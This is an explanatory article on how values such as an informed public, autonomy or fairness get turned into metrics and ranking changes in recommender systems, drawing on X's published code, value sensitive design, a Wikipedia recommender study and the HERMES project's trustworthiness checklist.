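# From Human Values to Ranking Algorithms: Process Frameworks for Recommender Systems

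## What has to happen before a value can change what a recommender shows?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill the feeds on Facebook and X, choose the next video on YouTube, build playlists on Spotify, and sort articles on news sites and products in online shops. Most large platforms order items mainly by what each person seems likely to click, watch or reply to. Critics want recommenders to serve other goals as well, such as keeping the public informed or giving unknown musicians a fair chance to be heard.

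*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses the word value for whatever a person or group considers important in life. Its authors include academics and people from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, which matters because companies publish little about how they do this work. The paper defines a stakeholder as anyone a recommender affects. That includes users, creators and the company that runs the system, but also people who never open the app, such as the residents of a quiet spot that suddenly fills with visitors because of a recommender.

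Values can conflict. A platform that guessed from someone's behaviour that they had a particular disease could direct them to early help, but making that guess at all may violate their privacy. Even when everyone agrees on a value, such as privacy or an informed public, someone has to express it as a number before a ranking algorithm can use it, because the algorithm ranks items by numerical scores. They then have to decide how much weight to give that number.

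### The ranking pipeline

Most large recommenders share a rough design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. First, in moderation, staff and software remove items that break the operator's rules. The remaining stages run when a person opens the feed. Candidate generation is a fast, crude search that cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. Ranking then scores each candidate and selects those with the highest scores. Many systems finish with reranking, which compares the top items with one another and moves some of them, for instance to break up a run of posts on one topic.

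Outsiders can follow the pipeline of X, formerly Twitter, more closely than any other platform's, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts through the version released in 2025. The software gathered some 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the viewer followed and others from strangers, then removed duplicates, posts the viewer had already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A model predicted 15 kinds of engagement for each remaining post, and a weighted sum of these predictions gave its base score. The software then adjusted that score with multipliers. By default, it multiplied the score by 0.75 if the post came from a stranger and by 0.75 if it was a reply, so a stranger's reply kept about 56% of its score. After some further filters, the software inserted advertisements and account suggestions.

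Operators can introduce a value at any of these stages, but the stage limits what the value can change. Reranking cannot promote an article that candidate generation never fetched. Diversity is a property of a set of items, so a model that scores posts one at a time cannot measure it. Operators therefore often handle diversity in reranking.

### The ranking score

The ranking score is the number a system gives each candidate in order to sort the feed. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

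score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ + other signals

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action on this item, such as liking it or replying to it, and each w is the weight the operator gives that action. The other signals can include the source's credibility or a prediction of whether the item tends to inspire people.

The industry calls the actions behind the p's "engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs in normal use of the platform and that somebody believes to correlate with value to the user, the operator or another stakeholder. By this definition, a click is engagement because an operator treats clicks as a sign of value, and the operator can be wrong.

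X has published its weights in some code releases and left them out of others. A file accompanying the 2023 release listed engagement weights, and according to the auditors Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The 2025 code contained 30 weights, all set to a default of zero, with the working values stored elsewhere, so the auditors could see which behaviours X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. On 13 August 2026 X released more code, saying it wanted to let people judge for themselves whether the system is fair, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. This release included the working weights, which Antipov (2026) lists in a Russian-language report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for reporting the post.

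The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past actions, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. In a hypothetical example, a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying to it and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. The like term adds 0.02, the reply term adds 0.025, and the report term subtracts a little under 0.005. Reports are, by Antipov's account, more than a thousand times less likely than likes on average, so a small weight would leave them with no influence.

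Now add a value. Suppose a team has found some way to rate every post from 0 to 1 for how well it informs people. Write E for the engagement part of the score and V for the new rating:

score = E + λV

The weight on the value is λ (lambda). In an invented example, post A is an entertaining quarrel and post B is a clear explanation of a new law.

| Post | E | V | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
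|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.08 |

B ranks above A when 0.6 + 0.8λ is greater than 0.9 + 0.1λ, which happens when λ exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Below that, the order of the two posts stays the same, even though the team has a value, a rating for it and a term for it in the formula.

λ works as an exchange rate: how much predicted engagement the operator will give up for one more unit of the value. Its size means little on its own. If the team had rated posts from 0 to 10, the order would flip at 0.043. If it had used (1 − λ)E + λV, so that the two weights add up to one, the flip would come at 0.3. Real systems contain dials of this kind. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, the last reranking step at X balances ranking score against variety with a setting of 0.65, where values nearer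 1 favour the score and values nearer 0 favour variety.

The value itself does not determine λ. Two editors can agree that the public should be well informed and still disagree about whether that is worth a 1% fall in reading time or a 10% one. Operators struggle to set even the ordinary engagement weights, where they have the fairly clear target of getting people to keep coming back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop whose 18 participants represented seven large platforms, among others. They found no consensus on how to estimate the best weights. Experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations, and existing usage data mixes the effect of the weights with differences between users. A team setting λ faces the same difficulties, and must first agree on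 what a good result would be. Platforms also change the weights in their formulas often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, and each change to E alters the effect of a given λ.

### The five links, and clickbait as an example

The λ formula starts with V already given and ends with the order of the posts. The full path runs from a value to a concept specific enough that people can recognise instances of it, then to a metric that quantifies the concept, then to a change in the ranking, and finally to an effect on people. Stray and colleagues describe a similar chain in their 2022 synthesis, from values through metrics and recommended items to outcomes. The concept should be a separate step because people who share a value often disagree about how to define it. Nearly everyone on a platform's staff may favour safety but still argue for months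 over what counts as hate speech.

Clickbait is an uncontroversial example of the whole chain. Early recommenders often showed people the items they were most likely to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines regardless of the article's quality. The value at stake was usefulness to the reader, and the concept was clickbait, roughly an item whose headline oversells its content.

Platforms tried more than one way to measure clickbait. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?* that Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the feed, because they reasoned that disappointed readers leave quickly. Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it. These simple measures missed too much, and most large systems moved to classifiers, models that learn to spot clickbait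 from examples people have labelled.

Dwell time and the classifier's output are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Proxies can be wrong in specific ways. For example, if older people read more slowly, dwell time will overstate their satisfaction.

Once a system has a score for clickbait, it can easily subtract a penalty from an item's ranking score, but the effect on people is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which are scores that rate an item the same way for every viewer. Removing the terms for clickbait and "ad farms" made the biggest difference. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A team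 that had judged the clickbait penalty on a one-month test would have had good reason to scrap it. The two-year result is also about activity, so it gives no direct evidence on whether people felt less cheated by what they read.

A team can also get four links right and still do harm at the fifth. Stray and colleagues warned in their 2021 paper that a recommender that optimizes for time spent in the app instead of clicks may show less clickbait but make its users more addicted.

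A process framework is a set of steps for getting from one link to the next, with some account of who does the work and what each step should produce. It differs from a list of ethical principles, which only names values, and from a ranking algorithm, which starts from a metric somebody else has chosen. Few frameworks cover all five links. The 2021 paper describes common industry practice in three phases, in which designers identify a troublesome category such as clickbait, operationalise it (turn the concept into a definite procedure for detecting it), and adjust the ranking. These phases cover the middle of the chain. They begin once the designers, who are not always the people harmed, have noticed a problem, and they don't include checking how people's lives are affected afterwards. The seven-step company procedure in the 2022 synthesis continues as far as monitoring outcomes, but it too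 starts after someone has picked the value. Value sensitive design, an older tradition from outside the recommender industry, gives far more attention to how that value is chosen.

### Why no ranking is free of values

An engineer might object that a recommender should simply show people what they want and leave values out of it. The objection has some force. This approach respects people's own choices, and Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises both time spent and retention compared with a chronological feed.

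Somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as a sign of what people want. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to combine clicks with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept using the site. YouTube could have said that either formula showed people what they wanted. X gives the predicted chance that a viewer will copy a link 40 times the weight of the predicted chance of a like, a ratio that reflects somebody's judgement about what matters.

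Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to preference. People click out of habit, because they do not know what else is on offer, or because they have stopped expecting anything better. A study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that what people click can even conflict with the values they profess. People may also want things that harm them. Stray and colleagues ask in the 2022 synthesis whether a recommender that can infer a user's eating disorder should keep serving the diet videos the user asks for, if research links such videos to bad outcomes. The operator has to decide whether the user's control over the feed matters more than the user's health.

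A chronological feed needs no predictions, but ranking newer posts above older ones is still a choice about what to favor. Accounts that post all day take up more room than those that post once a week, and a careful article from yesterday appears below this morning's jokes. The feed-building tool in *Bonsai* (2025) makes that choice explicit by treating recency as one factor alongside relevance and popularity, with weights that the user sets.

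Cunningham and colleagues cite tests from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed sorted largely by time. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of views that went to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. At Twitter, users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts among them was about 8% higher. The ordinary feeds in both comparisons also contained quality terms, through which earlier teams had built values into the ranking. The chronological groups lost those terms along with the engagement predictions, so these figures do not show that ranking by engagement reduces untrustworthy or abusive content.

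The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like). The law does not specify what that option should sort by, so platforms must still choose.

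## How does value sensitive design get from a value to a design requirement?

Choosing what a feed should sort by is a choice about values, and value sensitive design is a method for making such choices deliberately while designing the technology. According to Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024), Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed the method since the 1980s in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They use "value" in the same broad sense as Stray and colleagues.

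### Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) divides value sensitive design into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. The people affected are direct stakeholders if they use the system and indirect stakeholders if they don't. For a shop's recommender, the customer is a direct stakeholder, and a partner who learns of a surprise present from the recommendations on a shared screen is an indirect one.

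How a team defines a value can change what it works on. Friedman and two co-authors defined trust as a relation between people in which someone who is vulnerable to others believes they would do no harm even though they could. A US advisory board on computer science used the same word for systems that perform as expected. A team using the board's definition would concentrate on crashes and security holes, while one using Friedman's would also ask who runs the website and what they intend.

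Empirical investigations study people through surveys, interviews, experiments or records of behaviour. Researchers can examine how stakeholders understand a value, what they would give up for it, and whether they act as they say they do. They can also study the organisation that builds the system, including what it rewards its staff for. Technical investigations study the technology. For example, an office video system that shows colleagues as a blur gives them more privacy than one that shows them clearly, but makes it harder to tell who is around. Designers can examine an existing product this way or build a new one to support a chosen value.

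An early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, shows how the investigations inform one another. The researchers began with informed consent and took five criteria for it from fields such as research ethics: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from a five-year period against those criteria. By 1999 the browsers gave users more information and options than in 1995, but they still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain the possible harms and benefits. The team modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, and one click opened a tool for managing it. While evaluating the design, they found that their definition of informed consent was incomplete. Users who face too many requests for consent may grow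 numb to them and agree without thinking, so the researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

### The value hierarchy

Values are too abstract to build from directly, and Van de Poel distinguishes two steps for making them usable. The first, conceptualisation, defines what a value means in general. The second, specification, translates that meaning into norms and requirements for a particular product.

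Privacy has at least three common conceptions, and each would lead to a different health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface for deciding who sees what, and the database has to record their decisions. If it means contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting, so a doctor may see health data that an employer may not. Designers then have to find out what those norms are before building them in. *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) makes the same point about social media platforms, where different conceptions of a value also lead to different requirements.

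The value hierarchy, which Van de Poel proposed in 2013, is a diagram with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. A norm expresses what respecting the value involves in a given setting, and a requirement is specific enough for an engineer to build. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, draw a hierarchy for privacy with informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure as its three norms. Their requirements include explicit opt-in, which falls under consent, and homomorphic encryption, which falls under confidentiality and lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

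Each element in the diagram is there "for the sake of" the one above it. This can mean that the lower element is a means to the higher one, is a goal that contributes to it, enables it without contributing directly, or removes an obstacle to it. Designers can also start at the bottom, with an existing feature, and ask what it is for. A shop that asks this about its "only two left" label may conclude that the label informs customers, or that it hurries them.

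Each step down the diagram requires a judgement, because the level above does not logically entail the one below. A person can accept that privacy matters and still, without contradiction, reject explicit opt-in as the way to respect it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that norms suited to one setting may be insufficient or irrelevant in another. The diagram's main use is to let people who disagree find the step where their judgements differ.

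### A hierarchy for autonomy in a shop

An invented example shows how much discretion these judgements leave. An outdoor shop has ten recommendation slots on its front page, and its team wants to respect customers' autonomy. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, suggests relevant norms: support users' autonomy and avoid steering their decisions. It also suggests requirements, such as always revealing the available options. The team adapts these as follows.

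| Norm | Requirement | Relation to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer customers by guesses they have not approved | All ten places go to categories the customer has chosen | Removes an obstacle, hidden steering |
| Let customers see the alternatives | At least three of the ten places go to categories the customer has not chosen | Enables choice without making it |

If a customer ticks "tents" and "running shoes", the rule against guessing requires all ten places to go to tents and shoes, while the rule about alternatives requires at least three to go to stoves, maps or bicycles. No list can satisfy both. Each requirement is defensible, because people can lose autonomy when somebody steers them or when they never learn what else is on offer. Ranking autonomy against other values would not resolve the conflict, since both requirements serve autonomy.

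Van de Poel describes two strategies that might resolve the conflict. One is respecification, which means going back to the value and wording the requirements differently. The team could replace "only chosen categories" with "no unapproved guesses", then fill three places with products drawn at random from the rest of the shop. That meets both norms, but it gives three places to products the customer probably does not want. The hierarchy does not determine whether the number should be three or one, so the team faces the same kind of decision as an operator setting λ.

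The other strategy is innovation, finding a design that avoids the conflict. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts a lecture in which Van de Poel used the example of the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Netherlands. A dam would have protected the land from floods but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem, so engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. Similarly, the shop could put its alternatives on a separate shelf that customers open when they want to. This is probably best for the customer, but it resolves the dispute by adding a feature to the page and leaves the ranking unchanged.

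### A recommender for Wikipedia's volunteers

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted the approach, which designers had used mainly for products and interfaces, to algorithms. Their method has five steps:

1. Find out who the stakeholders are and what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to run the trial.
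4. Deploy the algorithms and refine them in response to feedback.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the system, whether it is accurate and what effect it has.

The researchers tried the method over nine months on English Wikipedia, where groups of volunteers called WikiProjects look after topics such as military history or medicine. The number of WikiProjects had peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The researchers wanted to recommend new members to the projects' organisers.

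For the first step, the researchers relied on earlier studies of newcomers and on a survey of organisers, answered by 59 members of 17 projects. Organisers preferred experienced editors, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep beginners because its pool of active editors was shrinking. Organisers who discussed how well an editor would fit a project tended to judge this by what the person edited, though earlier research had found that people with personal ties to a project's members also thrive there. Organisers also wanted to invite people themselves. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

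These findings shaped the design. The researchers dropped the idea of automatic invitations because organisers objected to it. They ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from experienced newcomers (100 to 999) because the experienced newcomers might crowd out the beginners in a single list. They built four algorithms instead of choosing one definition of fit, and put several suggestions from each into a table of about 12 names.

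Organisers received four batches of recommendations over six months, and the researchers changed the system in response to their complaints. Organisers noticed that some recommended editors had been vandals, so the researchers filtered out anyone with a block, a ban or a warning. Some organisers could not follow the reasoning behind two of the algorithms, so the researchers withdrew both and later brought one back with a new explanation. The 16 organisers who actively used the tool received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations.

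| Algorithm | What it ranks editors by | Average rating out of 5 | Invitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit-based | Overlap with the articles current members edit | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based | Similarity between the topics they edit and the project's | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Edits to current members' talk pages | 2.33 | 22% |

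Organisers rated the simplest algorithm highest by a wide margin. It also came closest to what they had asked for, so the ratings show that it matched the organisers' definition of fit. Whether the people it found became better members than those the bonds-based algorithm found remains unknown from these ratings.

Ranking the two groups separately had the intended result, with organisers inviting 34% of the experienced newcomers and 32% of the beginners. Edits to the project's articles fell by 62% from one week to the next among suitable experienced newcomers who received no message, and by 19% among those whom an organiser invited. This gap of 43 percentage points is statistically significant, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that organisers could look through a candidate's history before inviting them and may have picked people who would have stayed active anyway. The researchers also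 sent a standard invitation or a note of thanks to some suitable editors chosen at random, and neither message had a detectable effect.

The designers had translated the value of keeping beginners into a concept, a threshold and a separate ranking, but even an organiser's invitation made no detectable difference for beginners. One replied that they could not find the project page. A team that measured only invitation rates would have judged the design a success.

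Wikipedia suited the method because its community discusses proposals in public and organisers could overrule every recommendation. A commercial shop, by contrast, has customers who never meet one another and a company that owns the algorithm. In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues later applied the same approach to a machine-learning system that the Wikipedia community had created.

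### HERMES

KInIT, a Slovak research institute, applied value sensitive design to recommender systems with multiple stakeholders in HERMES, a two-year project that began in July 2024. KInIT's *HERMES* (2024) says the project aims to build trustworthy recommenders for online shopping and social networks, where providers, consumers and content producers want different things. According to *Towards Trustworthy Multi-stakeholder Recommender Systems*, by the project's Marcinčinová, Gavornik and colleagues (2025), researchers had paid little attention to trustworthiness in such systems.

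In *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, Kompan describes how the team, working with an e-commerce partner company, listed every group the recommender might affect and refined the list through a questionnaire and a workshop. They then sorted the groups into four categories by how strongly the system might affect their values and how much influence they had over its design. When recruiting, the team prioritized groups that the system affects strongly but that designers often leave out.

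The partner's technical staff answered a questionnaire about the system's purpose and setting. All participants then rated 31 values from Stray and colleagues on a five-point scale. The researchers used each group's ten highest-rated values to write scenarios that combined several values and forced participants to discuss trade-offs. Participants could also raise values missing from the list.

The team held separate three-hour workshops for the company's representatives, external stakeholders and technical collaborators. Each opened with an introduction to AI ethics and value sensitive design, because some participants knew little about recommenders. One researcher analysed each recording and others cross-checked the analysis. The researchers noted what people wanted, the value behind it, the norm it implied, the requirement that followed, any solution someone proposed and any conflict with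 what others wanted. They took the labels for values from the list of 31 and drew the norms and requirements from the discussions. The team then arranged the material in a hierarchy like Van de Poel's, with an extra layer of technical solutions at the bottom.

According to KInIT's *Project HERMES*, business participants stressed the company's goals and efficiency, while external stakeholders stressed users' well-being and effects on society. Developers favoured values they could put into operation, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability. A value without an obvious metric therefore needs someone other than a developer to argue for it.

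The technical solutions became a 23-item checklist, which the team went over with all the stakeholder groups in the workshops. Kompan then applied the checklist to the travel site Booking.com and the Slovak online bookshop Martinus.sk.

| Site | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Martinus.sk | 5 | 11 | 7 |

Booking.com and Martinus.sk both let users choose categories that interest them, give simple explanations such as "you might also like", and, in Kompan's judgement, offer the desired novelty and serendipity (pleasant surprise). Seven items received a "no" for both sites, including an incognito mode, a way for users to edit what the system has inferred about them, and buttons for "more like this" and "less like this". Only Booking.com lets people turn off personalisation permanently.

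Six checklist items are marked N/A for both sites. Kompan does not define N/A, but notes that some items require inside knowledge of the platform or its algorithm. The six include whether the platform profiles people using sensitive information, whether it recommends paid content against users' interests, and whether it checks for groups that it puts at a disadvantage. These are among the things customers would most want to know, but an outsider cannot learn them by looking at the website. The company's own staff could answer these items, so the checklist is better suited to self-assessment than to outside audits.

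A "yes" on the checklist does not necessarily mean that a site serves a value better. One item is a registration requirement for some content, which might protect children but also makes adults identify themselves. The checklist is "validated" in the sense that stakeholders approved it in workshops. HERMES has not shown that customers of a shop with 20 ticks are better off than customers of a shop with five.

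### Why most of the items are product features

Thirteen of the 23 items describe features outside the ranking itself. Six are controls for users, four are explanations, and the other three are the registration requirement, a connection to the authorities and a rule to stop recommending after a harmful chat. Several more concern the data that goes into the system. Only two describe a property of the recommended list that a team could optimise: novelty with serendipity, and diversity. Kompan gives no formula or target for either, and refers to "desired values of novelty" without specifying them.

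The checklist format probably explains part of this. A checklist can record whether a site has an incognito mode, but a ranking objective needs a measure and a weight, both of which come in degrees. The workshops may have had a similar effect. In three hours, someone new to recommenders can picture a button and decide whether they want it, but would struggle to say how much relevance to give up for diversity. Zhu and colleagues had similar trouble on Wikipedia, even with volunteers who knew the subject well. They say one of the method's main difficulties is explaining algorithms clearly enough for stakeholders to improve them.

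Features also make conflicts easy to settle, as the separate shelf did in the outdoor shop. If some customers want surprises and others do not, a switch lets each group choose. The company does not have to decide what the default ranking should favour, but if few people use the switch, that default still has most of the effect.

In value sensitive design, values can become ranking objectives. *Towards Recommendations for Value Sensitive Sustainable Consumption* treats shopping recommendations as an optimisation problem with several objectives, each representing a sustainability goal or a personal value. A genetic algorithm, which improves solutions through repeated variation and selection, helps search for good compromises. The evaluation used synthetic data, so it can show that the mathematics works but not that shoppers would accept the results. The research teams might borrow from also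 has weaknesses. According to KInIT, HERMES researchers examined five publications on recommenders with multiple objectives and found that reused code had carried errors from one study to the next.

### Objections and replies

Friedman's definition of a value covers whatever people consider important, including bad things. Van de Poel mentions people who think it important to treat others differently because of their race. Designers who accepted every stated value would have to design for that one too. He wants stakeholders and designers to deliberate together about which values there is good reason to pursue. Some critics complain that value sensitive design has no ethical theory for deciding this, and others that it relies too much on supposedly universal values. Van de Poel answers that designers work amid moral disagreement, so the method should not depend on a single ethical theory.

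Aizenberg and van den Hoven are more willing to commit to specific values. They start from dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, four values in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because EU members have formally agreed on them, and they accept that other societies may choose differently. This gives a team a firm starting point, but someone still has to decide what dignity means for a shop's front page.

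Value sensitive design gives researchers the power to decide whom to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) concedes that the method's theory and projects had not directly addressed power. HERMES made some progress by sorting groups by influence and recruiting those with little of it, but the company's staff still described the system's purpose, and most of the sessions took place in its offices. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) urges recommender researchers to borrow from deliberative democracy, which has long dealt with legitimacy and unequal power. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) notes that the field has few examples of how to bring a wide range of people's values into a recommender's design.

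Critics also say that the method identifies conflicts without settling them. Its defenders answer this criticism more fully. They include features that most stakeholders welcome ("value flows") and avoid features that some strongly oppose ("value dams"). The Wikipedia researchers did much the same when they ruled out automatic invitations. Besides respecification and innovation, Van de Poel describes two other strategies. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in a weighted ranking score, or they can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. People may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. Customers might want an off switch for personalisation because they value autonomy, while the company's lawyers might want one to reduce legal risk.

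These strategies narrow the choice, but they don't determine the weights or minimums. Van de Poel warns that if stakeholders negotiate these, the compromise may reflect who has the most power. The Wikipedia team avoided some of the problem by running four algorithms side by side. This worked because organisers were reading a table, whereas a feed can put only one item at the top.

The method helps least with optimisation. A requirement normally describes a condition that a product should meet, while a ranking model searches for whatever scores highest within those conditions. Suppose the outdoor shop trains its model to maximise clicks and reserves three places for unfamiliar categories. The model might fill them with the same discounted torch, water bottle and socks for everyone, because those get the most clicks. The list would meet the requirement, but customers would learn almost nothing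 about their alternatives.

Defenders can reply that designers are supposed to notice this and revise the requirement, as the cookie researchers revised their definition of consent. For this reason, Van de Poel calls for monitoring after launch. He also partly accepts the older objection that use, rather than design, determines which values a technology serves. But he maintains that design still affects what users can do. The objection is stronger for a recommender that keeps learning from its users, because its behaviour can drift from what the designers tested.

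Van de Poel accepts that the field has concentrated more on the early phases, such as finding and specifying values, than on turning those values into technical choices. He knows of few good, systematically evaluated examples of a team handling several values from start to finish. There are also no good methods yet for checking whether a finished design embeds the values its designers intended. Friedman and her co-authors proposed in 2021 that researchers collect failed projects as well as successful ones, because collections of design cases typically contain only successes.

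## What steps do platform teams take to build a value into a live ranking system?

Large platforms fairly often carry a value through to a finished algorithm, but value sensitive design has few documented cases of this. Stray and colleagues compared published cases in a 2021 paper and found that teams tended to go through the same three phases. Their 2022 synthesis, published in a journal in 2024, breaks the work into seven steps, drawn mainly from their own experience at several platforms. Both describe a team changing a recommender while people are using it.

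### Identification, operationalisation and adjustment

Identification begins when designers notice a bad outcome and define a concept for it. To operationalise the concept, staff can review items by hand, but on a large platform the team usually trains a model on labelled examples. These come from paid workers, or from users who flag spam or answer surveys. In the adjustment phase, the team changes the recommender to make the concept more or less common.

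A team can make the adjustment when it trains the ranking model, by adding the concept as an extra objective. It can also act at serving time, when the system assembles a feed, by adding, removing or moving items according to their classification. Or it can act at launch, by tracking how common the concept is as a headline metric and preferring product changes that improve it. An adjustment at launch does not appear in the ranking formula. X's published code, for example, shows a multiplier for replies, but it would not show whether managers had rejected every change that made abuse more common.

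One case in the 2021 paper is Spotify's work on fairness. In music, a few stars tend to get most of the attention, and artists whom nobody hears may leave the service. Spotify's researchers chose a definition suited to the product, in which a playlist is fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. This is easy to measure because Spotify knows how often people play each artist and can count how many popularity bands a playlist covers. The company could reward a higher count during training, track the count at launch, or swap songs to raise it when serving a playlist. But every playlist could count as fair even if the same little-known singer filled the bottom band each time, which would not help thousands of other little-known singers.

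Twitter tried to measure a harder concept, "healthy conversation". One version had four parts: shared attention (people are discussing the same things), shared reality (they rely on the same facts), variety of opinion, and receptivity to other people's views. A prototype used models trained on human labels. Twitter also tested a "toxicity" model from Jigsaw, a Google unit, as part of the metric. A toxicity score measures only a small part of the concept, since a thread in which everyone politely repeats the same false claim would be rated non-toxic. Such classifiers can also misread text in ways biased by race and gender. Stray and colleagues report no resulting change in Twitter's ranking, so the case illustrates identification and operationalisation but not adjustment. Facebook did use "meaningful social interactions", a proxy for well-being, in its ranking, but by 2021 it had published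 nothing about how this affected users.

### The synthesis's list of values

Designers can only identify problems they think to look for, and a list of values may prompt them to look for more. To make such a list, Stray and colleagues started from four earlier compilations: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC user study, a collection of well-being metrics relevant to AI, and a process for ethical design from the engineering association IEEE. They then invited members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of roughly 100 organisations, to discuss the combined list. About 40 people responded. Of the 29 who gave their sector, 14 worked in civil society, eight in industry and seven in academia.

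Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The authors had expected this and tried to offset it by adding "techno-moral virtues" from several cultures, the feminist ethic of care, and African traditions that stress the bonds between people. These additions broaden the list, but they are a weak substitute for asking people elsewhere. A product team cannot learn from a book on African philosophy how someone in Lagos would weigh those bonds against privacy. The authors do not rank the values or present the list as universal.

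The appendix lists 31 values, which HERMES later used in its workshops. For each value, Stray and colleagues give a definition, one or more example indicators, and usually an example of a design that might promote it.

| Value | Example indicator | Example design |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | News quizzes | News recommenders, trending topics |
| Inspiration | A questionnaire on feeling inspired | Ranking items higher if a classifier finds them inspiring |
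| Mental health | The Warwick-Edinburgh well-being questionnaire | Screen-time limits, "take a break" notices |
| Tradition | Share of locally produced content | Promoting cultural events |
| Progress | The UN's Human Development Index | None known |

Some of these indicators are much more useful to an engineer than others. A team can recalculate the share of local content every hour. A well-being questionnaire reaches few users and covers their whole lives, of which the feed is a small part. The Human Development Index describes entire countries, so no experiment on a feed will measurably change it. For most values, a team still has to find a metric that responds within weeks and applies to single items or feeds.

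Researchers have kept the list's broad themes. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* uses almost the same ones to evaluate recommenders from the perspectives of several groups. On a music service, for instance, usefulness includes both helping listeners find music they like and helping artists reach interested listeners.

### Political diversity, from the idea to a metric

The synthesis explains its seven steps through a hypothetical news recommender. The designers want readers to understand several political perspectives, and they hope that a more diverse feed will help. They are assuming that the feed lacks diversity now and that seeing more diverse content makes people more tolerant.

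The team first researches unintended consequences. It studies earlier attempts to create tolerance by exposing people to other groups' views, including those that failed. It can also run studies with its own users to see how articles from several perspectives affect their knowledge and attitudes. It should look in particular for backfire effects, in which people reject the unfamiliar view. The team also needs good reason to expect that the change won't damage other values, which in practice often means that no other metric may fall by more than a set amount.

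A team that did this research thoroughly might begin to doubt the project. Studies cited in the synthesis found that news personalisation does not seem to produce a less diverse selection than human editors do. People who use social media read a wider range of news sources than people who don't, although they also read more partisan ones. Americans who were paid to stay off social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised in their views on issues. An attempted replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that two weeks away increased ethnic polarisation, apparently because the platform gave some people contact with other groups that they lacked offline. Both experiments removed social media altogether, so they provide little evidence about the effects of changing a ranking, but they suggest that the same product can have opposite effects in different places.

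In the second step, the team narrows the concept and develops a metric for it. Stray and colleagues choose "productive" diversity, meaning disagreement that is ultimately constructive. Raters answer a question about sets of articles, such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" The team uses their answers to train a model that predicts whether raters would answer yes for a new set.

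The wording of the question leaves much to the raters' judgment. Some will accept a centre-left column next to a centre-right one, while others will want a party from outside the mainstream. Some will find an angry article constructive if its facts are right. The model will learn the majority's judgments, and the product team, which normally chooses the metric, may never discuss them. The finished metric's construct validity, meaning how well it captures the concept it is supposed to capture, therefore depends partly on who the raters are.

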